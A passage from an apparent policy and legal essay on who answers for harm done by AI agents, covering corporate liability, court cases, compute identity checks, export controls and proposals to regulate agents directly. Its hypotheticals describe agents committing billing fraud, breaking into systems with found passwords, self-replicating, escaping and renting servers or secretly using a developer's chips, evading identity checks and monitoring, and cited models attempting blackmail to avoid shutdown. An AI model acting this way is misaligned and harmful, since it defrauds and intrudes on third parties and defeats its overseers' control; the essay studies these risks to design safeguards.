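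An article on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, illustrates the difficulty using a hypothetical hospital that is short of money. The hospital tells an AI agent to handle its billing, maximise its receipts and obey the law. After some months the agent calculates that the hospital will not survive on its present income and begins to assign false codes that make the government pay more. Health-care fraud carries up to ten years in prison, but only for someone who acts "knowingly and willfully", and no one at the hospital did. Managers may have been negligent in failing to notice, but negligence is not enough for this offence. Convicting them only because they were in charge would conflict with the constitutional rule that serious punishment requires some personal blame. The hospital itself is also hard to convict, because no employee had an intent that a court could attribute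 to it. Some American courts have treated a company as knowing everything that its employees knew between them, but this does not help prosecutors if no employee knew anything about the false codes.

English law has traditionally been stricter about whose guilt counts as the company's. In *Tesco Supermarkets v. Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that a shop manager's fault was not the company's, because only those who formed its "directing mind and will", such as its directors, could be identified with it. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 relaxed this rule for fraud and other economic crimes, making a company guilty if a senior manager commits the offence while acting within his or her authority. A bill the government introduced in 2025 proposed to extend the change to all offences. These reforms widen the group of managers whose guilt a prosecutor can attribute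 to the company, but that group does not include AI agents.

In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), the American law professor Mihailis Diamantis argues that the law should treat some of a company's algorithms as its employees for purposes of liability. An algorithm would qualify if the company exercised substantial control over it and benefited substantially from it. The company would then be criminally or civilly liable for the algorithm's harmful acts, just as if a human employee had done them. Diamantis warns that without some such rule, companies can avoid liability by automating the work. His test would cover both the hospital and the freight company. Just Security raises a similar possibility under *New York Central*, and suggests that companies may come to need codes of conduct for their AI systems and to supervise them as they do staff.

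The main objection is that this supplies the missing employee but not the employee's guilty mind. Someone or something in the hospital's billing office must still have acted "knowingly and willfully". The Mondaq article expresses doubt that AI has intent in the sense that criminal law requires. It adds that even if courts treated AI as having intent, an agent's reasoning is often too opaque for anyone to prove what it intended. Ayres and Balkin's presumption that programs intend foreseeable consequences would supply the intent, but the conviction would then rest on an intention that the court had presumed. Gervais and Nay refuse to ascribe guilt to the machine, arguing that it cannot be punished, deterred or shamed.

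This objection seems decisive if a prosecutor asks a court to read Diamantis's rule into today's statutes, but it has less force if a legislature enacts the rule. Corporate guilt is already a legal fiction, and under the proposal the company, not the algorithm, would pay the fine. But the rule could lead only to fines, not prison, because counting the agent as an employee does not make any human being guilty.

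### Civil claims and the Amazon case

Victims who sue for money have a much easier task. Just Security describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case about a chatbot that misinformed a passenger about the airline's discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. The company tried to avoid liability by treating the chatbot as something distinct from itself. The tribunal disagreed, ruling that Air Canada must answer for whatever appears on its website and had committed negligent misrepresentation. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, the company called the chatbot a neutral tool for users' self-expression. The court allowed the claims to proceed in 2025. Gervais and Nay stress that the court looked at the product's design and the foreseeable risk, and did not need to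 decide whether a chatbot can intend anything.

The most closely watched American case on agents is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a civil claim under the hacking statute. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. Amazon objected that the Assistant was entering customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. Amazon sued after technical blocks and a formal demand to stop had failed. On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California, Maxine Chesney, granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. The injunction never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

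A civil claimant under the Act must show intentional access without authorisation, information obtained from a protected computer, and losses of at least $5,000 within a year. At the appeal hearing in June, the judges struggled with the first requirement. According to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia, Judge John Hinderaker said the 1986 law was not really built for AI and asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

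The court avoided that question. On 4 August 2026 it lifted the injunction, holding that the statute covers access by a person and that the Assistant is a tool. The ruling depended heavily on technical details, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Comet runs on the user's machine. The Assistant takes screenshots there and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so the judges concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. A parallel claim under California's computer-crime statute failed for the same reason.

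The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the rule mattered in this civil case because the same words govern civil and criminal liability, and a ruling for Amazon might have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access.

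The August decision was only a judgment about Amazon's chances on the evidence so far, and Amazon is still pursuing the case. On 10 September the appeals court rejected another attempt by the company to keep Perplexity out (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). By 21 September Amazon was back in the trial court with an amended complaint, which alleges that Perplexity told the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

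The decision partly supports the reply, because the court attributed the agent's act to a person. But the Assistant had done what its users asked. If a court applied the same reasoning to the freight company, the act and the state of mind might belong to different parties, and then neither party would have violated the statute. The company would have accessed the port's system without meaning to. The developer might have known that its model sometimes used stray passwords, but it would not have accessed anything if its servers never contacted the port's.

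The legal result may differ for other agents. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that a developer runs a greater risk if its agent is more autonomous, or if its own servers connect directly to the target. The court also left open claims in contract and tort, and the port's natural claim is negligence. The port would have to prove that the freight company owed it a duty of care, breached that duty, for example by giving an agent unsupervised access to old emails full of passwords, and so caused the loss. Proof that someone meant to break in would not be required.

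In California, a defendant can no longer answer such a claim by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars that defense for anyone who developed, modified or used the system. The port would still have to prove its case, and the freight company could still argue that the break-in was unforeseeable or that the port's own security was to blame. Alston & Bird note that the law applies to civil liability and leaves federal criminal law unchanged.

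Banning a single defence does not stop autonomy from protecting defendants in less direct ways. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave only a general instruction, did not know about the copying and could not supervise it, so the usual grounds for secondary liability are missing. The developer can argue that its product has many lawful uses. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that every human in the chain has a defence. They propose that courts work out who shaped the agent's goals, foresight and safeguards, and divide the blame accordingly. The example shows that knowing everyone involved is not always enough to make one of them pay, though it does not show that a negligence claim would fail, because copyright law has its own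 tests for secondary liability.

### Defendants who cannot pay or cannot be traced

The reply is strongest when the victim knows who deployed the agent and the deployer has money. The freight company meets both conditions, and the prospect of a large bill gives it a reason to limit what its agent can reach. Civil liability is not one of the four instruments, however, so the reply adds a fifth safeguard without fixing the weakness in criminal law. The addition could still help a good deal. In the invented example, all four instruments fail together 6.6 per cent of the time. If civil liability failed 10 per cent of the time against directed harm and 30 per cent against unintended harm, all five would fail together 2.0 per cent of the time. But damages are paid after the harm is done, so they prevent harm only if deployers expect to pay them.

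A small company whose agent disables a hospital network may owe far more than it owns. Once a company's possible liability exceeds its assets, increasing that liability does not make the company more careful. Gervais and Nay suggest compulsory insurance or pooled compensation funds, which would at least compensate victims. They also concede that criminal law is the hardest area for their approach and should remain a backstop. Their answer to the gravest harms, for which people most want punishment, is therefore mainly compensation.

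Some AI agents have no traceable deployer. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the economist Shruti Rajagopalan writes that for two thousand years the law has recognised non-human legal persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but always through human officeholders whom courts could locate, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent can act in the world without legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human fills the officeholder's role.

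The web shop whose owner has died is a mild case, since defrauded customers might recover something from the estate. They would have less chance of recovering anything from an escaped copy of a model. Even a registered company might not help them much. Gervais and Nay say that several American states allow an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. A court could order such a company to pay whatever was in its account, but there might be no manager to question and no one who had taken more care for fear of being sued.

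## The reply that identity checks and chip controls bind any actor

Courts assign blame after harm has occurred, whereas know-your-customer (KYC) rules and export controls act earlier, by helping determine who can obtain compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. On one view, this makes motive much less important. A chemist who keeps poisons behind the counter makes them harder to get for a murderer, a careless gardener and a small child, without needing to know what any of them intends. Similarly, a model that has escaped from its developer needs servers as much as a spy does, and a provider that turns away customers it cannot identify might stop both.

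The reply works for an agent that has to acquire compute, but it is much weaker for one that already has all the compute it needs.

### What happens after the first step

*Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk by Ngo (2024), makes the most general argument for this reply. Ngo proposes that people stop dividing AI risks into misuse and misalignment, because misusing an AI agent mostly means telling it to do something on its own. Suppose a criminal orders one agent to steal a hospital's records, and another agent decides on the same theft as a shortcut in a harmless task. Both agents then look for a weak point in the network, collect passwords and rent a server to hold the stolen files. In Ngo's view, the two processes look identical in many ways "except for the very first bit", which is where the aim came from.

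If so, a defence that acts at a later step should work against both. Ngo gives several technical examples. Developers need much the same monitoring equipment to watch for misbehaving models as for misbehaving users. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it receives an input that an attacker has chosen as a hidden trigger. A deceptive model may also behave well until something makes it switch, so detecting the two is a similar problem. Ngo also compares jailbreaking, in which a person writes a message that gets a model to break its rules, with one AI system sending another a hidden message that has the same effect.

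These are analogies, and Ngo offers no experiments to support them. They are most convincing for defences that monitor what an AI system does. KYC rules and export controls mostly involve checking a customer, often before any work begins. Ngo's argument extends to them only if the agent has to pass such a check after it has started to go wrong. Both hospital thieves would face a check when they rented the server, but not if they kept the files on a computer they already controlled.

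### Identity checks for large amounts of compute

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, worked out an early version of such a check in detail. They wanted the US government to make cloud companies, which rent out compute, identify the customers who use the most of it. The scheme would have worked in four steps:

1. The government sets a threshold, measured as the total number of calculations a customer's project uses. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the level needed to train GPT-4, then a leading model, whose training had cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models would have qualified.
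2. The provider counts the chip-hours that it already records for billing. Warnings at, say, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold tell it which customers are getting close.
3. Before crossing the threshold, the customer supplies proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and owners, and a general account of what the compute is for. The provider checks the names against government registers and lists.
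4. The provider keeps watching for unexpected changes in use, and reports customers who match a "high-risk" profile. One warning sign is money from an unclear source. The government can order the provider to cut a customer off.

Banking shows how such a scheme can fail. From 1972 to 1985, American regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 brought a sharp rise in reports, but also more evasion. Customers split their deposits to stay below the threshold of $10,000 in a day, above which banks had to report transactions. An AI developer could similarly try to split a training run between several providers, although this is harder than splitting a deposit. Training works best on thousands of closely connected chips, and an order of that size usually involves talks with a sales team.

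In a footnote, Egan and Heim consider a customer that is not human, an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more compute, for instance to copy itself. They recommend measures to ensure that anyone who gains access to compute is a legitimate legal entity, which would keep such a model out. This is the simplest form of the reply, because a provider can check whether a customer is a legal entity without knowing why it wants servers.

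The footnote sits awkwardly with the rest of the scheme, though, because the threshold is far too high to catch a model that only wants to run. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, supported a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the figure in a presidential order of October 2023. A single server with eight chips can run many capable models. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of a leading AI chip of that year, the server would take

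10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 × 10¹⁰ seconds

to reach the threshold, or nearly 400 years. Egan and Heim acknowledged that their paper dealt with developing models and left the compute for running them to later work. To stop an escaped copy, a provider would have to check small customers too.

### The American proposal of January 2024

The rule that the US Department of Commerce proposed in January 2024 would have done this, at least for foreigners. Its duty to identify customers has no minimum size. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024), a law firm's guide to the proposal, lists what a provider must collect before it opens an account for a foreign customer: a name, an address, where the customer will use the service, the means and source of payment, an email address and a telephone number. Corporate customers must also name the account's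 beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The provider must record the internet addresses the customer logs in from, and keep all this information for at least two years after the account closes.

The provider then has to verify the customer's identity, with documents or by other means. It must have written procedures for failed verification, covering when to refuse an account, what a customer may do while checks continue, and when to close an account it still cannot verify. If an American provider learns that a foreign reseller is not running the same checks, it has to end the reseller's account within 30 days unless the reseller corrects this.

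The proposal would also require providers to report large training runs by foreign customers, but only when they have "knowledge" that a transaction could result in one. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and the government could infer that awareness from wilful blindness. The provider would have 15 days to send the customer's details and facts about the run, such as the estimated number of operations. The department left the technical definition of a large model for a later notice.

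Neither duty depends on the customer's motive, although the government presented the rule as a measure against criminals and spies. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), Under Secretary Alan Estevez said that the rule "puts foreign malicious cyber actors on notice". The rule still supports the reply, because an agent without identity documents would fail the identity check whatever the rule's purpose.

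One of the exemptions may work better against misbehaving agents than the rule itself. According to Gibson Dunn, the department could excuse a provider from identity checks if it ran an adequate programme to detect and respond to "red flags", meaning signs that someone is using its servers for malicious cyber activity. A server that starts probing thousands of strangers' computers looks suspicious whether a criminal, an honest company's agent or an escaped model controls it. Such monitoring is the kind of later defence that Ngo describes, and it can also catch a customer who has already passed an identity check.

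### The rule and related bills in December 2026

The proposal apparently never became law. Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and Gibson Dunn expected a final version within months, with compliance due a year after that. As of December 2026, there is no sign of a final version, and AGORA still lists the rule as a proposal.

The two duties come from different executive orders. Customer identification comes from one that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021. A notice in the Federal Register (2026), which continues the national emergency over foreign cyber attacks, still cites that order, so the department probably has the authority to finish the identification requirement. The duty to report training runs came from President Biden's order of October 2023, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

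In January 2026 Congressman Josh Gottheimer drafted a bill that would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require identity checks on foreign cloud customers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026) would also make providers tell the intelligence agencies when someone linked to certain foreign entities was using their servers. The identity checks would apply regardless of motive, but the department would bar a customer with such links only after finding that it was using the service for malicious cyber activity. The department would also report to Congress each year on the share of these customers who had "malicious intent".

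In June, Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, introduced a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, and Gottheimer said it would help them do so "when bad actors are trying to use our own cloud infrastructure", as IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports. A cloud company that sees an honest customer's agent behaving oddly might not know whether this counts as misuse. Neither bill seems to have passed.

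The reply has an immediate practical weakness because the American identity check most likely to stop an agent from renting servers is still a draft. Cloud companies check customers for their own reasons, mainly to make sure they get paid, but a working credit card may be enough for that.

### How export controls select buyers

Export controls on physical chips are in force. The Commerce Department decides which exports need a licence. It is also solely responsible for investigating violations, according to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress.

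A single licence may involve checks on the destination, the user and the use. Under the January 2026 rule on certain chips for China, the destination alone makes a licence necessary. The conditions in the Federal Register limit total shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive. They also exclude buyers and uses that other export rules prohibit.

Exporters do much of the checking. The law firm Miller & Chevalier describes a January 2025 rule that introduced a "Know Your Customer" vetting form and lists of approved chip designers and packaging companies. An exporter can ask who owns a buyer and where its parent company is based, and can compare the size of an order with the buyer's stated business. But the exporter can hardly discover what aims a model will develop two years after training starts. The usual standard, "knowledge" of a forbidden use,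 does not require the exporter to do so.

Even ordinary uses of chips are hard to see after delivery. Comparing physical chips with rented compute, Heim and Egan point out that an exporter controls the first destination but has no direct control over resale, and cannot watch or stop what the owner does with the chips. A cloud provider can see how much compute each customer uses and can switch it off at any time. Heim and Egan therefore prefer supervised renting to a general ban, which they fear would push customers towards less regulated countries.

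In 2023, a Chinese company that could not buy controlled chips could legally rent time on them through a cloud provider, and nobody supervised these rentals. This was still a problem three years later. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed International, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, had sold Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips.

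The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, closes much of this gap. It requires exporters, chip factories and data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. A data centre that begins to supply significant compute to a Chinese-owned company after its chips arrive needs a licence at that point. Operators cannot avoid the licence requirement by spreading the work over several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, as Morrison Foerster explain.

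The rule's summary and background section refer to data centres abroad. A chip sale between two American companies inside the United States is not an export, so the new control does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents compute there. The unfinished identification rule was meant to deal with such customers.

The US government has twice given up on a broader system. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November rule formally removed it. In March 2026 the Commerce Department also withdrew a draft that would have required American approval for AI chip exports worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). A worldwide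 licence would have come closer to making every buyer ask permission, whereas the present system stops buyers mainly because of where they or their parent companies are based.

### A foreign developer

If a company in Shenzhen wants to train a large model, a seller needs a licence to supply it with advanced American chips, and a data centre in Malaysia needs one to rent it a significant number of them. Both requirements apply whatever the company intends, so a business that plans to forecast the weather faces the same obstacle as an army contractor, at least until an official reviews the application.

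The reply is strongest here. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes Moolenaar's praise for the November rule as a step towards keeping chips out of "ill-intentioned hands", but the rule also keeps them from many buyers who mean no harm. If the Shenzhen company would have trained a model that later escaped its control, the licence requirement might prevent that accident even if no one foresaw it.

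Developers can still evade these checks and controls by using front companies, smuggling chips or renting amounts of compute below the threshold. A more basic limit is that a developer's nationality is a poor guide to how careful it is. A reckless laboratory in a friendly country can often buy chips that a cautious one in Shenzhen cannot. The Bureau of Industry and Security also exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online shops and social media, because they do not pose the same threat to national security. That exemption makes sense if the danger is a hostile army, but it depends on the customer's stated use for the chips, not on whether the system will follow instructions.

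### An agent that rents its own servers

An escaped copy of a model must supply a name, an address and a means of payment to open a cloud account. Under the 2024 proposal, it would have to supply much more information and pass verification. An honest application would fail because the model has no passport or certificate of incorporation. A provider that carried out the checks properly would therefore stop the model without needing to suspect that the applicant was an AI.

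How often this would happen depends on whether agents can obtain convincing identities and money, which is a question to settle with evidence about their abilities. The proposal's wording leaves some gaps regardless. Its detailed questions are for foreign customers, so an agent that posed as an American could avoid most of them. An agent might also persuade or pay a real person to open the account, and the provider would then have accurate records of someone who had very little to do with what happened on the servers.

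The export rules are even less suited to this case. They apply to the party that supplies the chips, and the November control depends on where the customer or its parent company has its headquarters, which an escaped model does not have. The model also needs far less compute than the threshold of several hundred advanced chips. The AI Diffusion Rule came closer to covering this case because it would have controlled exports of certain model weights, but that control has gone. Even if it were still in place, it would rely on the exporter applying for a licence, which a model copying its own weights to a foreign server would not do.

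Many agents would not need to open a new account. Suppose the freight company's agent decides it could analyse port traffic faster with twenty more servers, and orders them through the company's existing cloud account. The provider has already verified the company, and sees a customer with a good payment record buying a little more than usual. The monitoring that Egan and Heim proposed would detect a large, unexplained increase, but not an increase this small.

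### A model on its own developer's servers

Ngo accepts that misaligned systems pose very different threats depending on where they run, and contrasts a server in the Bahamas with the computers of an AI company or a major military. Whether KYC rules and export controls can constrain such a system depends almost entirely on its location in this sense.

Suppose a well-known American developer trains a model in its own data centre. The model comes to pursue an aim nobody gave it and secretly uses some of the developer's chips to run a second copy of itself. The developer bought those chips lawfully in the United States, so no exporter needed a licence. The November rule introduced a licence requirement for five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, but it would not have applied even if the developer had put the chips there, because the rule excludes companies with American headquarters as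 long as the government receives certain reports.

Renting the chips would change little. The cloud provider would have the developer's verified name, a list of its directors and a reliable source of payment. The developer would truthfully say that it wanted to train and run AI models. The 2024 proposal would not require a report on the training run, because it covers only foreign customers. These checks would not stop the misaligned model, because they examine the developer, and the developer is legitimate.

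The provider is also unlikely to notice later. Egan and Heim explain that cloud companies promise their customers privacy, and that some offer "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for the provider to look at a customer's data. The provider sees chip-hours and perhaps how the chips are connected. If the second copy runs on machines the developer had already reserved, the bill may be the same. The provider is not being wilfully blind, because it has no particular fact to avoid learning.

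Egan and Heim thought it could be desirable for technology companies to monitor and record their internal use of compute as part of such a scheme. They added that covering internal use would probably require a new presidential order, because the 2021 order applies to companies that sell cloud services. Even then, the developer would be checking its own identity. Records of internal use could reveal an unexplained process on the cluster, but that benefit comes from supervising the machines rather than from checking identities.

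The result differs from the Shenzhen company's case because the order of events is different. That company has a plan before it looks for compute, so a licensing officer or cloud provider has a chance to refuse. The developer's model has compute from the start and develops its aim later, perhaps because of the training that the compute made possible. By then it doesn't need anyone's permission to get compute. The freight company's agent was in much the same position when it entered the port's system, since it needed only an old email and the servers it was already running on.

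A very good identity check can add almost nothing if most agents do their damage with compute that somebody has lawfully given them. In the invented example of joint failure, all four instruments fail together 6.6 per cent of the time, almost entirely because each fails 90 per cent of the time against unintended harm. Suppose that KYC rules stop nine out of ten agents that need new servers, but none that already have enough. Joint failure then falls to 4.0 per cent if half of unintended harms require new servers, but stays at 6.6 per cent if only a tenth do.

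### Fewer developers as a form of protection

Defenders can answer that these rules do not have to stop a misaligned model directly. Training a leading model takes a huge number of chips. If export controls and identity checks leave fewer organisations able to train one, there will be fewer places where a dangerous model might appear, and even fewer where an escaped copy could find enough compute to run at scale.

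The arithmetic can be impressive. Suppose that each developer of advanced models has a 2 per cent chance per year of losing control of one, independently of the others. With 20 developers, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33

or 33 per cent. With five developers it is about 10 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how a rule could greatly reduce unintended harm without recognising a single misaligned model.

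The calculation assumes that the five remaining developers are as careful as before. If the loss of competitors made them complacent, or if governments pressed them to keep their work secret, each one's risk might rise to 4 per cent and the combined risk to 18 per cent. That is still well below 33 per cent, so the argument holds even if the developers become a good deal less careful. It is weaker if some accidents would do far more harm than others. The developers that keep their chips under American rules include those with the most capable models, and one accident at such a company could do more harm than several at the laboratories that the rules exclude.

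Ngo's talk suggests another drawback of chip controls. He proposes replacing the categories of misuse and misalignment with a single category, the "misaligned coalition", meaning a group of humans and AI systems that tries to seize power illegitimately, regardless of who leads it. People who fear small coalitions, such as terrorist groups, have reason to restrict access to AI, while those who fear large ones worry about concentrating it. Chip controls help against small coalitions but may increase the danger from large ones, because they leave more of the world's compute with a few companies and governments that the controls aren't meant to stop.

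Identity checks could also help governments decide whom to supervise, by showing which companies are buying enough compute to train a leading model and should therefore have their models tested. Heim and Egan suggested collecting figures every six months on how much compute American providers rent to each region, partly to catch developers who split up their orders. How much this helps depends on what officials do with the information.

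The most promising version also makes access to compute depend on safety conditions. Egan and Heim proposed that if the voluntary safety commitments of leading AI companies became compulsory, providers could confirm that a customer was following them before granting access to large amounts of compute. The provider could later suspend a developer that broke the conditions, which would shut down any misaligned model on its servers along with the developer's other work there. This could stop a misaligned model that a legitimate developer runs on rented servers, which an identity check alone cannot do. It would not cover developers that own their data centres unless the government extended it to them. It also needs a binding safety standard for providers to enforce, but the federal testing framework in the executive order of June 2026 is voluntary.

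## The proposal to regulate agents and their developers directly

A rule that applies only when someone intended the harm would not cover the freight company's agent, because nobody wanted it to break into the port's system. Some legal scholars and members of Congress therefore want duties that apply whether or not anyone meant harm. They disagree mainly about whether those duties should fall on the agent or on the company that built the model.

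Each proposal drops one or two parts of the human-bad-actor assumption (a person behind the act, identification, intent, deterrence and a checkpoint) and relies more on the others.

### Identifiers for agents

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier, linked to information that anyone dealing with that copy could look up. A number plate similarly leads to a car's owner, even when the driver injures someone without meaning to. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib call the link between an agent's actions and a responsible human "thin" identity, and compare it to know-your-customer (KYC) rules in banking.

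A cloud provider checks its customer when the account opens, but an agent would carry its identifier wherever it went, so every site could check it. When the freight company's agent logged in with a former contractor's password, the port's system would detect that the password and identifier belonged to different companies, and could refuse entry. Even if the agent got in, the port's staff could phone the freight company within minutes instead of losing their database for a day.

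The scheme does not depend on intent, but it does need each identifier to lead to a living person or a working company. The web shop's identifier would lead investigators to an owner who has died.

Two American bills take up the idea. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require consumer agents to keep records of their actions and work under a documented, limited authorisation that the user can revoke. It would also create a list of vetted suppliers that people could use to establish human ownership of an agent, according to CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*. A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards that help companies spot agents on their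 networks and "know exactly who's behind them". Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that these standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though federal contractors would face some pressure to adopt them. Both bills had been announced by September 2026, and neither seems to have become law.

An identifier covers only the agents that carry one. Police enforce number plates by stopping cars without them, and websites would similarly have to turn away unidentified agents, which would require telling agents from people. Amazon complained that Perplexity's shopping agent entered customers' accounts without identifying itself, and an escaped copy of a model would have far stronger reasons to pass as human. Voluntary identifiers would therefore mostly label the agents of honest companies, which would still be of some use in cases like the freight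 company's, where the company is honest.

### Agents that obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that the law impose duties on AI agents and require developers to design agents that comply with them. An agent could have duties without having any rights, so it would not need to become a legal person. Because current models can read statutes and cases in ordinary language, O'Keefe and colleagues think programmers no longer need to translate a few legal rules into code, the approach earlier writers imagined. A future agent could look up the law that applies to its task and consult a lawyer when the answer is unclear.

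They contrast such an agent with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its user and considers the law only for the penalties it might bring. A henchman avoids crimes that would probably get its user into trouble, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but it breaks the law when the gain is large enough and detection is unlikely. Making users liable for their agents does not fully solve this, because it gives a henchman no reason to avoid a crime that nobody will trace.

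O'Keefe and colleagues mainly want agents to have a duty to follow the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, and would let them take some legal risks. They think the case is strongest in government, where immunity rules often protect officials from lawsuits, and are unsure how far it extends beyond such high-stakes settings. In many cases, fines and damages could enforce this duty. For the most dangerous uses, anyone who wanted to deploy an agent would first have to show that it follows the law. O'Keefe and colleagues also mention technical barriers that would keep lawbreaking agents off large-scale computing infrastructure. Access to compute would then depend on how the agent behaves, whereas the identity checks in the 2024 cloud proposal apply only to the customer.

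Much of the article is about people who give agents unlawful orders, which is ordinary misuse. But an agent that refuses illegal orders should also reject illegal shortcuts it finds itself, which is what the freight company needed its agent to do. The proposal does not depend on human intent or on the threat of punishment at the moment of the act. It still relies on a developer who can design the agent properly and, in its strictest form, on a checkpoint before deployment.

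Requiring developers to build agents that follow the law does not make a misaligned agent comply, because such an agent already fails to do what its developer wants. O'Keefe and colleagues describe law-following as a form of alignment, so their proposal has the same weaknesses as today's alignment methods. For example, an agent might refuse to use passwords it comes across during testing, then use one after it is deployed.

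This is most damaging for a system that hides its aims. It matters less when an agent carelessly takes a shortcut, because the agent may never have considered whether the login was lawful, and more training could well help. Testers can also check an agent's behavior against the law, which is long, public and fairly detailed, unlike a developer's private intentions.

### Sanctions against the agent

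Arbel and colleagues doubt that tracing each act to a human will be enough, because agents make many decisions that no human reviews and may reach their goals by harmful means without telling anyone. They argue that the law should therefore give agents their own incentives. An agent does not have to be conscious to respond to incentives. A competent agent will avoid a harmful shortcut if the sanction would set back its goal more than the shortcut would advance it.

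Some invented numbers show what this would take. Suppose the freight company's agent has a 30 per cent chance of explaining the late containers by lawful means and a 90 per cent chance if it breaks in. If the port detects the break-in, a court orders the company to discard the agent's answer. With *p* as the chance of detection, the break-in succeeds with probability

0.9 × (1 − *p*)

which falls below 0.3 only if *p* is more than two-thirds. That is a lot to ask of a port's security staff.

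Now suppose the agent has ten similar tasks ahead, each with a 30 per cent chance of success by lawful means, and would lose all of them on detection. Staying within the law gives it an expected 3.3 successes (0.3 + 10 × 0.3). Breaking in on the first task gives it 3.9 × (1 − *p*), so lawful conduct is better once *p*, the chance of detection, exceeds about 15 per cent. A much lower chance of detection can therefore deter an agent that has more to lose.

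A court must first work out which agent to sanction, because penalising the wrong one deters nothing. Arbel and colleagues open with a story about how hard that could be. In 2030, a householder lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the network has been entering nearby systems with default passwords, including a defence contractor's. Some of the models involved no longer exist, and the one that approved the change gives a version number that nobody recognises. It is also unclear whether the assistant and its copies count as one agent or eighteen.

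Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Every legally valid act would need the company's digital certificate, which the human owner would give to an AI manager. The manager could pass limited permissions to other agents. Since the company would hold the money and computing power its agents needed, the manager would have good reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals. Companies whose managers chose badly would waste their resources and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with stable goals, which a court could usefully fine. They call this "thick" identity, and think legislation would have to require it because too few people would adopt it voluntarily.

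This proposal does not require human intent. It still relies on deterrence, but not only of humans. It requires more identification than any of the other proposals, because both a stable AI agent and a human owner must be identified. A court could hold the owner responsible for failing to prevent avoidable harm.

An agent may not respond as the argument predicts. The freight company's agent had one report to write. Once it has delivered the report, a fine can't interfere with that goal, and the ten future tasks matter to the agent only if its goals include them. Developers could try to build agents that plan ahead and guard their resources, but those traits could also make an agent harder to switch off. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. These experiments suggest that threatening a model's goals can change what it does, but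 the models responded by attacking the people who made the threat. A court also couldn't take anything from an escaped copy running on stolen computing power, because the copy would own nothing.

### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Under other proposals, liability depends on what the developer did, not on the agent's motives. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) models its proposal on the British offence of failing to prevent fraud, which Parliament created in 2023. Prosecutors must show that someone associated with a large organisation committed fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

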